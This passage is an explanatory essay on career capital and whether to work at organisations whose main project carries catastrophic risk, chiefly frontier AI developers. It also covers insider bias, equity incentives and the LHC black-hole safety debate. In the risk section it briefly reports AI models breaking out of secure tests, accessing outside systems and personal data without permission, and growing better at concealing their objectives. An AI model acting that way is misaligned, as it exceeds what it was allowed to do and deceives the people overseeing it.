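# Career capital and the ethics of working for organisations whose main projects carry large risks

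## Career capital, risky organisations and the two questions they raise

A machine-learning engineer thinks that advanced AI might kill everyone, and a company that builds it offers her a job on a team trying to make its systems safer. The job pays more than she could earn elsewhere, and she would learn a great deal. But she wonders whether, after four years there, she could still tell if the company was doing something terrible.

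Physicists faced choices like hers when the United States set out to build the atomic bomb in the 1940s, and weapons scientists still face them. Critics of particle physics have raised a related worry about large colliders, which a few people feared might destroy the Earth. Today people argue most about *frontier AI developers*, companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known.

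### Career capital

Much of what the engineer would gain is *career capital*, meaning the skills, connections, credentials, reputation, savings and character that a job leaves a person with for later work. The term is most common among effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. *Our new series on building skills* (2024), from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists five parts: skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character, and "runway" (savings). The EA Forum's *Career capital* leaves out character. It adds that the value of career capital is roughly proportional to the years a person has left to use it, which is why advisers urge young people to build it.

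Character belongs on the list because a good job can damage it more easily than the other parts. Two years at a leading company will almost certainly improve an engineer's skills, but they may also change what she cares about. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted for *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) warned against these jobs because colleagues may influence employees to change their minds for reasons they would not endorse. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat worried about the risks, but it considers the danger a real drawback. Reputation can suffer too, since a government or an independent testing body may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in the company she would be judging.

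### What makes an organisation risky in this sense

The dangerous project is the main business of the engineer's prospective employer. A chemicals firm with one hazardous plant could close the plant and keep trading, but a frontier AI developer could not easily stop developing frontier AI and do the same. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which registered the company's shares for public sale, states that the company's public purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports the company's admission that its success depends in large part on having the best frontier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core of the business plan as recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. According to Hindustan Times'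 *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week of July 2026. Computing power is an imperfect measure of safety effort, because some safety work, such as writing a policy, needs hardly any.

Employees, investors and customers choose to deal with the company, but nearly all of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have not made that choice or agreed to the risk. No one could compensate them, either. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover such an event. Anthropic's models have already intruded on outsiders in smaller ways. Mills writes that four of them got into other organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests, and that in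 one incident a model accessed an individual's personal information.

Informed people also disagree widely about how likely the catastrophe is. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the 25% also covers severe misuse and the breakdown of social systems. Nolan also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The typical machine-learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave 5% for extinction or something similarly severe. Others, among them Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, think such fears are misplaced.

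Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour. He added that models from several developers had recently broken out of secure tests and hacked into real companies. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. A badly aligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to control later models. Marks says that the companies continue because of commercial pressure and because they fear that less responsible rivals would otherwise build the technology first. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that Anthropic's founders have had another reason from the start, which is their belief that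 serious safety research requires advanced models to work on.

Companies write risk sections partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning to investors is weak evidence of what anyone believes. (Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understated the danger.) The personal statements are stronger evidence. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers also signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

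Cigarettes kill some of their users every year, and statisticians can estimate the deaths. A person considering a job at a cigarette manufacturer may find the moral question hard, but she knows what she would be contributing to. At an AI developer, by contrast, the engineer and her future manager could agree on every moral principle and still disagree about whether she should take the job, because she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and he puts it at 0.1%.

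Working there would not settle their disagreement. If she is right, and her 10% is spread evenly over ten years, the chance of five quiet years is about 95%. If he is right, five quiet years are almost certain. Five quiet years are therefore very weak evidence about which of them is right, although they may feel like strong evidence of safety to someone who has lived through them.

### Roles, pay and secrecy

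The engineer's contribution would depend first on the role. *Safety roles* aim directly at reducing the risk, through alignment research, policies for releasing new models, or security against the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system). *Capabilities roles* make the systems more powerful, through larger training runs, better designs or better hardware. *Supporting roles*, such as sales, recruitment and communications, keep the company running and growing. 80,000 Hours thinks that the vast majority of jobs at these companies mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI progress, and it advises people to avoid those jobs unless they greatly trust the leadership.

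A job title alone does not show which kind of work a person does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is widely regarded as an alignment technique, but it has arguably also sped up the whole field of AI. 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for safety work.

Pay consists of a salary and *equity*, a stake in the ownership of the company. Some equity is stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed when the company grants them, so the holder gains if the share price rises. Restricted stock units are promises of the shares themselves. Both normally *vest*, which means that the employee earns them in instalments by staying and usually gives up any unvested part if she leaves. At Anthropic, most stock units vest over four years, and they came with a further condition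 tied to the company's stock-market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Before the listing, even an employee who had stayed the full four years held only a promise of shares and had a direct interest in the listing going ahead.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) describes an example from the filing. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received 14 million options in 2024 at $1.30 a share. A quarter vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years, at about 292,000 options a month. At the listing price of $83, each monthly instalment is worth roughly $24 million before tax. Very few employees have a grant of that size, but those with smaller grants on the same schedule can also calculate how much each further month of staying is worth.

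These prices rose fast in 2026. In February, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported, from an unnamed source, a plan to let staff sell shares at a company valuation of at least $350 billion. In April, holders including current and former employees sold shares at $25.91 each, according to the filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). In November, the company listed at $83 a share, more than three times the April price, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*.

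For what the staff own, the filing confirms totals only. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, and holders of its options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Everything about individuals is an outside estimate:

- Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) spreads all the options and stock units over the current staff and arrives at an average of about $44 million each. The sum includes unvested awards, and early employees hold far more than recent ones.
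- Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimates that 96% of the staff hold equity worth more than $1 million, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports.
- Sacra, a research firm, counts only vested equity and finds about 2,800 current and former employees above $1 million. Reuters, whose report The Business Times carried, could not verify either firm's estimates.

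Staff outside research can also earn large sums. A 2024 advertisement for an administrative job at Anthropic, which involved managing calendars and expense claims, offered a salary of $140,000 to $190,000, plus equity, which it described as a major part of the pay.

OpenAI is not publicly listed, but investors reportedly valued it at $852 billion in March 2026. Its British subsidiary's accounts for 2025 show 110 employees. Dagens PS calculated in *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (2026) that their salaries averaged about £791,000 and their share awards about £1.5 million. The figure for share awards is an accounting cost, and until the company lists, staff can in practice sell their shares only at special sales to investors.

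People call this kind of pay *golden handcuffs* because it makes leaving so expensive. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, says that very few people have left Anthropic and that the staff understand what they would give up. His remark shows that the incentive exists, but not that it keeps people there, since employees who believe in the company would stay as well. Generosity doesn't remove the conflict either. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that its longer-serving employees pledge to charity, up to half of their vested holdings, so an engineer who plans to give her money away still does more good, by her own standards, when the share price is higher.

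Employees also know secrets about unreleased models, failed tests and weak security, and since the listing many of these could move a share price. Anthropic's staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day and may sell a further 35% once the company has published its first results. After that, Mint reports, most must set the number, price and date of each sale at least 30 days ahead, a rule meant to let executives keep speaking openly to staff. Secrecy leaves outsiders with less information than insiders, and some companies have also restricted what people may say after they leave, as OpenAI did until 2024.

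### Two questions

The engineer faces two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whose judgement of the project she should trust. This is a question about evidence, and answering it means considering who knows most, who has reason to misjudge the project, and how to weigh knowledge against possible bias. The second is the moral question of whether she may, or should, work there, which covers both whether the job is permissible and whether it is the best use she could make of her working life.

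Answering the first question does not answer the second. Jacob Coxon worked for three years on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger but still works at Anthropic.

Bad judgement inside a company would not settle whether it is right to work there either. Even if people with careers invested in the project cannot see it clearly, it might still be right for the engineer to take a security job there, since a careless company's models need guarding at least as much as a careful one's. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems does good however responsible the company is, and that working in its communications department does not.

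Career capital matters to both questions. An insider who condemns the project risks losing her career capital, and a newcomer may hope to build enough to do good later.

Both questions arise in any plan to influence the company from within. The engineer takes a safety role, earns her colleagues' trust, and uses it to argue, perhaps, for delaying a release that ought to wait or running a test that someone wants to skip. Each time she has to notice that something is wrong, object, and be willing to resign if objecting fails. She would have little formal power. Under the structure Anthropic set out for its listing, the co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the special shares for other employees carry votes only on certain limited matters.

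The plan therefore depends heavily on her judgement. Suppose, for illustration, that on her first day she would recognise nine out of ten bad decisions, but that after four years of vesting shares and like-minded colleagues she would recognise only three. The good she can do would fall by two-thirds, while any contribution she makes to the project's speed would stay the same. She may not notice the change, because she would be relying on the same judgement to detect it.

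80,000 Hours advises people who take these jobs to keep friends, savings and intellectual influences outside the company, and to be ready to quit. Even outside advice can have ties to the companies. The charity discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Before she accepts, the engineer has to estimate how well her judgement would hold up in the job, and many of the people who know most about that have already taken such jobs themselves.

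## The argument that people with careers invested in a project judge it badly

Suppose that before she accepts the job, the engineer asks ten people at the company whether its work is safe enough to continue, and all ten say yes. They know far more about the company's systems than she does. They would also lose a great deal if the answer were no. The argument for discounting what they say runs as follows:

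1. If the project proved too dangerous to continue, its staff would lose income, standing and much of the value of their specialised skills.
2. Those who have given years to it would have to accept that the years were wasted or did harm, which is painful.
3. People who already believed in the project were more likely to join it.
4. Their colleagues have the same stake, so talking the matter over at work may not correct a mistake.
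5. Staff who criticise the project can lose access to its information and its people, and some have signed contracts that silence them even after they leave.
6. Therefore, when staff say that the project is safe, outsiders should give their word less weight than the word of equally knowledgeable people with nothing to lose.

The fear of loss and the pain of regret work through *motivated reasoning*, which means weighing evidence to support what one wants to be true. Psychologists have tried to measure the strength of this effect in experiments on self-persuasion and sunk costs. The premise about joining doesn't require anyone to reason badly. If half of a hundred qualified engineers think a project too dangerous and refuse to apply, the company will hire from the other half, and a survey of its staff will find almost complete confidence in the project although nobody has changed her mind.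 Fear of losing access may change what a person says in public without changing what she believes. An outsider who hears a reassurance usually can't tell which of these causes produced it, but each is a reason to give it less weight.

Nothing in the argument implies that the staff are lying, or even that they are wrong.

### The black hole case

The fullest treatment of the argument concerns the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator 27 kilometres around, which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to switch on in 2008. It was built to collide protons at seven times the energy of its nearest rival. A few people feared that a collision would create a microscopic black hole, which would settle inside the Earth and consume it. Some telephoned the laboratory in tears. Others went to court in Switzerland, Germany, Hawaii and Strasbourg, but Cartlidge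 (2010), in *Law and the end of the world*, reports that no court ruled on the merits. The Swiss suit failed because CERN's treaties give it immunity, and the Hawaiian suit failed because the judge found that American funding for the machine did not give the court jurisdiction.

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Eric Johnson, then a law professor at the University of North Dakota, asked what a judge should do if a suit to stop a particle collider went ahead. He thought that no judge could evaluate the physics, and that a judge could not simply defer to expert witnesses either, because an injunction would damage the career of almost any particle physicist who testified. He wrote that the experts were "either afraid for their livelihoods or afraid for their lives" (quoted in MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole*). He proposed that the judge instead use four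 tests to examine the people and institutions behind the safety case.

One test is whether the theory behind the safety case might be defective, for instance because it is new or physicists still dispute it. Another is whether the safety case contains plain mistakes. Competent physicists had made serious mistakes before. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb overlooked the effect of one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with three times the expected force. Fallout reached a Japanese trawler outside the exclusion zone and killed one of its crew.

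Johnson called his third test "credulity and neglect", meaning honest self-deception and the pressure to agree. He thought CERN looked vulnerable to both. At a talk there, the theorist John Ellis asked anyone who believed that microscopic black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then laughed and reminded the audience that he was holding a laser. The joke is thin evidence of intimidation. Johnson's other example is better. When the physicist Francesco Calogero published a critical article about the risks of an earlier collider, he thanked several colleagues without naming them because he did not want to tie them to his views.

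The last test, on bias and influence, is the one closest to the engineer's problem. Johnson asked readers to imagine that CERN made medicines. Five of its own employees would be vouching for a new drug, and they would be relying on a paper by one of the five and an outside scientist who already had a visiting post at the firm arranged. He thought the public would call that a scandal. The outside scientist was Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the employee was Michelangelo Mangano. (Johnson slightly overstated the point about the panel. Its report places one of the five, Igor Tkachev, at an institute in Moscow, although Johnson later noted that an earlier version had listed him at CERN.)

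He found similar ties behind every major safety paper on the LHC and on its predecessor, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island. He argued that particle physicists are no more immune to conflicts of interest than anyone else. Some physicists agreed with him about the remedy. Adrian Kent of Cambridge wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help assess it, well before it began. Calogero proposed two teams, one to analyse the risk as objectively as possible and the other to try to prove the experiment dangerous.

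Defenders of the LHC sometimes replied that physicists love their children and would hardly risk destroying the planet. Johnson answered that nobody suspected them of accepting a large risk, but that they might accept a small risk that other people would refuse, in return for the experiment of a lifetime. He pointed to an early safety paper on RHIC, in which physicists calculated that on one set of assumptions the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 5,000, and called this a "comfortable" margin. After Kent criticised them, they lowered the figure to 1 in 50,000 and stopped judging what risk was acceptable. Johnson treats 1 in 5,000 as a risk they were happy to run, which is a little unfair, since it was an upper limit under pessimistic assumptions. Still, "comfortable" was a value judgement, and people who expected to use the machine had made it on everyone else's behalf.

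Johnson also worked out what a physicist with private doubts about the collider could expect. If she speaks up and the collider runs safely, people laugh at her. If it destroys the Earth, she is proved right but dies with everyone else. If her warning stops the collider, she takes the blame for ending the most exciting project in her field, and nobody will find out whether she was right. Only a physicist who supports the collider and turns out to be correct can expect a pleasant outcome.

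### A safety case that kept changing

Twelve years later Johnson's *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* added a fifth test, for fraud, and put more weight on the history of the reassurances. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the LHC could, if space has extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN panel concluded that any such black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes should lose energy and shrink. Nobody has observed this radiation, and William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, questioned it soon after the panel's report. In 2008 CERN produced a new case based on astronomy. The conclusion was the same each time, and Johnson suggested that the physicists might have been looking for arguments to fit it.

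He thought Ellis, who had worked on the 2008 review, had more or less confirmed this. Ellis told Cartlidge that new speculations about accelerator safety always come back to the same answer, and that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". He added that the community had a right to expect CERN to show that its safety arguments were valid.

The history is less damning than Johnson makes it. Physicists discovered each of the problems, and Giddings, who helped overturn the 1999 assurance, later helped write the 2008 safety paper. A community protecting its machine at all costs would not have published a reason to fear it during construction. All but one of the 2003 panel's members came from outside CERN, and they too found no danger. Johnson is also wrong that CERN dropped the argument from Hawking radiation in 2008. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*,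 Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) still expected black holes to evaporate before they reached the detector walls, and added an argument that would hold even if Hawking was wrong.

### What outsiders can check

That argument starts from cosmic rays, which are particles from space that can hit the Earth with more energy than the LHC can produce. According to Ellis and colleagues, rays of at least the LHC's energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth's surface about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ times per second, or roughly once in 600,000 years. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so around 250,000 of these rays arrive every second. Over 4.5 billion years that makes more than 3 × 10²² collisions. About 10¹⁷ were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors over its planned lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore repeated the whole experiment on the Earth about a hundred thousand times,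 and readers can check this arithmetic themselves.

The cosmic-ray argument has a gap, however. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving at close to the speed of light and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas the LHC's protons collide head-on and could leave one almost at rest. Giddings and Mangano tried to close this gap in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). They argued that most such black holes should carry an electric charge, and that ordinary matter would slow a charged one until it stopped inside the Earth, even if a cosmic ray had made it. The Earth's survival therefore shows that charged ones are harmless. For neutral ones, they turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, the burnt-out remains of stars, which are dense enough to stop them.

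Giddings and Mangano then considered how fast a trapped black hole would grow, which depends on the distance at which extra dimensions begin to strengthen gravity. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole in the Earth would take longer than the solar system's natural life to do any harm. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see and know to be more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case. At each uncertain step, they chose the assumption least favourable to their conclusion, taking the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in white dwarfs.

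None of this depends on who employs Mangano. An astronomer who does not care about colliders can check the ages of white dwarfs, and the calculations are public. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, went through them and argued that the danger remained. Giddings and Mangano answered some of his points but, by Johnson's account, not all. Peskin, who was at Stanford and had no post at CERN to protect, explained the reasoning to other physicists in *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?* He also offered weaker evidence, remarking that his well-informed colleagues were all planning sabbaticals in Geneva and none was moving to Melbourne. Their travel plans show that they were sincere, but also that they were looking forward to using the machine.

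Ellis disliked Johnson's paper and compared it to the prosecution in a Perry Mason trial. He did not see how a court could avoid asking whether the science was right. Don Lincoln, a physicist at Fermilab who also worked on one of the LHC's experiments, feared that a "silver tongue" might decide the fate of a scientific project. They have a point, because a judge who applied only Johnson's tests could find CERN's safety case badly compromised even though it was correct.

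Yet public arguments still require some trust. The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, whom Johnson cites, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster. Johnson borrows a rough error rate from the life sciences, where as many as 1 article in 100 may contain mistakes serious enough to justify a retraction. If CERN's argument has the same chance of being wrong, and a wrong argument would leave a one in a million chance of disaster, the overall risk is one in a hundred million. That is small but far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that somebody made a mistake. So it still matters whether the people who checked the work wanted to find mistakes.

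The engineer is much worse placed to judge the risk than CERN's neighbours were. Frontier AI models have no natural precedent like the cosmic-ray collisions that have occurred for billions of years. Much of the evidence about any particular model comes from internal tests that outsiders do not see, so she has to rely mostly on what people tell her.

### What a motive does to testimony

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. A proof does not fail because a bribed mathematician wrote it, since anyone competent can check the steps. But if he just reports that he has checked a proof and found it sound, the bribe matters a great deal, because the listener has only his word. Johnson's suspicions are therefore a weak reason to doubt the cosmic-ray calculation, and a somewhat stronger reason to doubt a bare assurance that there is no risk "of any significance".

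How much an expert's reassurance should count depends on how much less likely she would be to give it if the project were dangerous. Suppose 300 of 1,000 projects are unsafe, so an engineer initially puts the danger of any one of them at 30%. An independent expert calls a safe project safe nine times out of ten, and wrongly calls an unsafe one safe two times out of ten. Across all 1,000 projects, she would give 630 correct reassurances and 60 false ones. After hearing "safe" from her, the engineer should put the danger at 60 out of 690, or about 9%.

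An expert who works on the project might call a safe project safe 95% of the time, but also call an unsafe one safe 70% of the time. Across 1,000 projects, 300 of them unsafe, he would give 665 correct reassurances and 210 false ones. His reassurance therefore lowers her estimate of the danger only from 30% to 24% (210 out of 875). His warning would raise it to 72%, because he would give 90 true warnings and 35 false ones.

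| Who speaks | Verdict | Chance of this verdict if safe | Chance if unsafe | Danger afterwards (30% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | Safe | 0.90 | 0.20 | 9% |
| Interested expert | Safe | 0.95 | 0.70 | 24% |
| Independent expert | Unsafe | 0.10 | 0.80 | 77% |
| Interested expert | Unsafe | 0.05 | 0.30 | 72% |

So an interest in the project removes most of the value of an insider's reassurance but little of the value of his warning. Lawyers have long given extra weight to statements that damage the person who makes them, which they call testimony against interest. With these numbers, the insider's warning is slightly weaker evidence than the independent expert's, because he still raises a false alarm about one safe project in twenty. If he did so for only one in fifty, his warning would raise the probability that the project is dangerous to 87%, and it would be the strongest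 evidence available.

An insider's silence is even weaker evidence of safety than her reassurance. Suppose that she would say nothing publicly about 98% of safe projects and 90% of unsafe ones, because she has so much to lose by speaking. Her silence then lowers the probability that a project is unsafe only from 30% to 28%. This is why Johnson was unimpressed that hardly any particle physicists had objected to CERN's review. About half of the world's particle physicists do research there, and many of the rest are their friends and collaborators.

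Ellis's remark need not imply dishonesty, since a physicist asked to inspect a perpetual-motion machine also knows the result in advance, and for a good reason. But by the same arithmetic, if a panel would have declared all 1,000 projects safe, its verdict leaves the probability of danger unchanged at 30%. Any confidence the 2008 review deserves therefore has to come from its arguments, because the five physicists' signatures add none.

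If the engineer's ten colleagues had each reached their view separately, their reassurances would together lower her estimate of the danger to about 2%, even though each is weak evidence alone, coming from an expert with a stake in the project. But if all ten read the same internal reports, eat lunch together and take their opinion from the same respected team leader, their reassurances count as only one, and her estimate stays at 24%. A real company lies somewhere between these two cases. She would learn more from one person who had formed a view before joining than from another five who had picked theirs up in the office.

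### Insiders know more

Staff can reply that independence is no use without knowledge. An outsider who has never seen an unreleased model or its test results may be unbiased but still guessing, and so is not automatically a better guide to the model than the person who trained it. The example supports this reply. If an independent but badly informed expert calls 60% of safe projects and 45% of unsafe ones safe, the chance that a project she calls safe is actually unsafe is 24%, the same as for the insider.

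So someone independent needs to see what the insiders see, which is roughly what Kent and Calogero wanted. CERN could claim to have partly done this. James Gillies, its head of communications, told Cartlidge that the committee that endorsed the safety report included scientists from outside CERN, and that the study had been peer reviewed. In particle physics, it is hard to find enough people who are both qualified and independent. Frontier AI has a similar problem, because the companies can outbid almost anyone for the people who understand their systems best.

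An insider's knowledge also makes his warnings more credible than his reassurances. When Samuel Marks of Anthropic writes that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, he knows the field and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure.

### Critics have careers too

Ellis suggested that some of the LHC's critics were motivated by money, and Johnson took this as a sign of groupthink. As a point about evidence, Ellis's suggestion deserves a better answer. Nearly every premise of the argument also applies to people who make a career of opposing a technology. Someone who has built a reputation on warning about it, or who runs a charity that exists to oppose it, would lose income and standing if it proved harmless. She would also have wasted years, her friends share her opinions, and she chose the work because she already believed in it.

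So a professional critic's judgment should get the same discount, in the opposite direction. If she calls 95% of unsafe projects and 70% of safe ones unsafe, her warning raises the probability that a project is unsafe only from 30% to 37%. If she says the project is safe, the probability drops to 7%. Johnson is a good test case, since he kept publishing about the collider for more than a decade and had some stake in its safety remaining an open question. By this standard, his most informative statement is that the odds of disaster seem "quite slim".

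Campaigners against a project may also have careers invested in their view, but their bias does not make the staff's reassurances more reliable. The stakes are not always equal, either. A campaigner may have a salary and a reputation to lose, but very few campaigners hold anything like the equity that Anthropic's staff held at its listing. Readers should discount testimony from either side according to the size of the speaker's stake.

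It is sometimes hard to tell which claims a person's career stake would favour. When an employee of an AI company says that AI could kill everyone, this looks like testimony against interest, but many people take it for marketing, on the theory that a product which might end the world must be very powerful and so worth investing in. A general warning that AI is dangerous fits this theory, because it can also encourage people to buy from the company that seems careful. It is much harder to explain "Our company should not release this model" as marketing, so an outsider can safely give that warning more weight.

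### Would refusing equity help?

If a financial stake makes a safety researcher's reassurances less credible, she might make them more believable by refusing shares. AI safety researchers argued about this when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic. Those in favour of refusing said that someone who judges whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if it isn't. Carlsmith decided to accept equity for now, but agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that a decision such as dropping out of the AI race could cost staff with shares a lot of money.

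An Anthropic employee who holds equity replied that he had never noticed its value influencing him when he argued for measures that would cost the company money. He thought that his friends, his secure and prestigious job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge biased him far more. One critic answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them. This is true, so the employee's introspection is weak evidence. Others accepted that colleagues might bias people more than shares do, and concluded that a careful person would try to counter both influences.

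One can also argue that holding equity makes a person *more* credible. An employee who urges a delay can tell her colleagues that it will cost her as much as it costs them. This could persuade them, since they know what the shares are worth and how a delay would affect the price. It works less well on the public, who struggle to tell what is in the company's interest and may suspect a hidden advantage in whatever she says.

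The example suggests that each side is right about a different kind of job. Equity undermines reassurances most, so an engineer who certifies models as fit for release has the most to gain by refusing it. One who expects mainly to raise alarms among colleagues would gain less, and might lose a little. Refusing also has drawbacks. She could have given the money away, and if only safety staff are expected to go without equity, strong researchers may choose capabilities roles instead. A company could avoid that by paying its safety staff the same amount in cash, but they would still depend on the company for their salaries, and most of their friends would still work there.

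## The case for refusing to work there

The engineer could avoid these ties by turning the job down. Several people who share her fear of AI think she should, even if the job is a safety role. Most of their arguments are about consequences, and better information about the company could in principle answer them. Philosophers have also given reasons for refusing that would hold even if her refusal changed nothing.

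### No workable plan

Software engineers have often asked Joe Rogero whether to work for a frontier developer, and in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025) he writes that his answer is always no. He argues that these companies mainly produce research that makes AI more powerful, and that none of them has a workable plan for aligning an AI smarter than people. If such an AI would kill everyone, helping to build it is among the gravest mistakes a person can make.

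Rogero objects that most safety work at these companies either helps them keep building more powerful models or gives them an excuse to do so. A method of controlling today's model makes the next product easier to sell, and a test for dangerous abilities gives engineers a score to improve. Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, depends on AIs as good as human researchers, so somebody has to build those before anyone has solved alignment. The objection therefore covers the many applicants who intend to do only safety work, even though Rogero doesn't expect their managers to force them into capabilities research.

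He would judge a company by whether it could notice that its safety efforts were failing and would then stop. He thinks every major developer fails this test. He also rejects the usual reasons for joining. A newcomer who hopes to raise the alarm will probably not see the most sensitive information, can blow the whistle only once, and may never find evidence that outsiders would recognise as proof. One who hopes to slow the company down will find that its speed depends on the most reckless competitor. One who hopes to learn is probably already good enough to do research elsewhere if the company would hire her. He would rather she worked on AI policy or joined an independent research group.

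Rogero works on the communications team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity known for its pessimism about AI, so his verdict deserves less weight, as any professional critic's would. Readers can still examine his reasons. Samuel Marks's admission that no reliable method of alignment exists supports part of Rogero's main reason, but it doesn't establish his prediction that the companies will not find one in time.

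One reader asked Rogero how anyone would align these systems if the companies building them employed no alignment researchers, since outside research is useless unless somebody inside applies it. He replied that ordinary engineers could follow a reliable method if outsiders published one. That may be optimistic, but he was also advising one more person not to join, which is different from wanting the companies to have no safety teams.

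Another reader argued that if a company had even a 20% chance of building a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person), raising it to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one employee. A third replied with a calculation that assumed researchers at charities would have an 80% chance of solving the problem if they had enough time, and that either success would be enough. The employee's extra 0.01 percentage points matter only if the charities fail, which happens one time in five, so they raise the overall chance of success by 0.002 points. But if her work speeds up AI, it leaves the charities less time, which matters whenever the company fails, or four times in five. If this cuts the charities' chances by 0.0025 points, the gain and loss cancel out.

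The sum is correct, but it depends heavily on the 80%. If the charities' chance were only 5%, she could reduce that chance by nearly five times as much before doing net harm. The readers disagreed about this. The one who favoured joining expected successful alignment to look like ordinary machine-learning research, done on the most advanced models. His opponent thought the companies were only pretending to try. So someone could agree with Rogero that AI is extremely dangerous and still reject his advice, if she thinks the people with the best chance of making it safe work at the companies.

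### Influence and silence

Holly Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, tells anyone who already works for a frontier developer to quit. She argues that a company of a thousand will change the one worried person who joins it, not the other way round. In 2016 she had favoured putting safety-minded people into OpenAI, when the companies were small and newcomers might still set their standards. She thinks that chance had gone by the time ChatGPT succeeded, because the companies then had an extremely valuable product and were racing each other. She cites OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams, which she says proved expendable.

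She is more worried about the effect on people outside the companies. Some keep quiet about the danger because they have signed agreements, but others because they hope to be hired, want to cooperate with people who work there, or trust friends who do. If she is right, one person taking a job at such a company can lead several others to withhold public criticism.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that, from what he had seen, corruption was not inevitable. He also suspected that people who wanted jobs in AI policy were more guarded in what they said than people who dealt with the companies. He thought Elmore had shown that some people should stay away from the companies, but not that everyone should. He added that employees' work can be taken more seriously. He thought a safety paper from Google DeepMind had influenced public debate much more than the same paper would have if an unknown group had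 published it.

Elmore considers such papers toothless. She wants the public to see training ever larger models as wrong until someone can show it is safe, and she thinks countries are more likely to agree on limits than researchers are to solve alignment. Cotton-Barratt thinks a pause would be harder to achieve than any past treaty against the spread of weapons, because AI is worth so much money. If he is right, the outspoken movement Elmore hopes for would give up influence inside the companies for a campaign that will probably fail.

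A commenter named Jason offered a simpler reason for caution. He suspected that almost everyone believes they influence other people more than other people influence them. Across a whole group the two must balance, so many of them are wrong. This doesn't show who is wrong, but a new employee with no authority probably is. Finding out whether AI companies do change their employees' minds would take evidence, and people in this discussion mostly offered impressions. Jason suggested that anyone who took such a job should announce beforehand which events would make them reconsider and which would make them leave.

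### Lending a company talent and a good name

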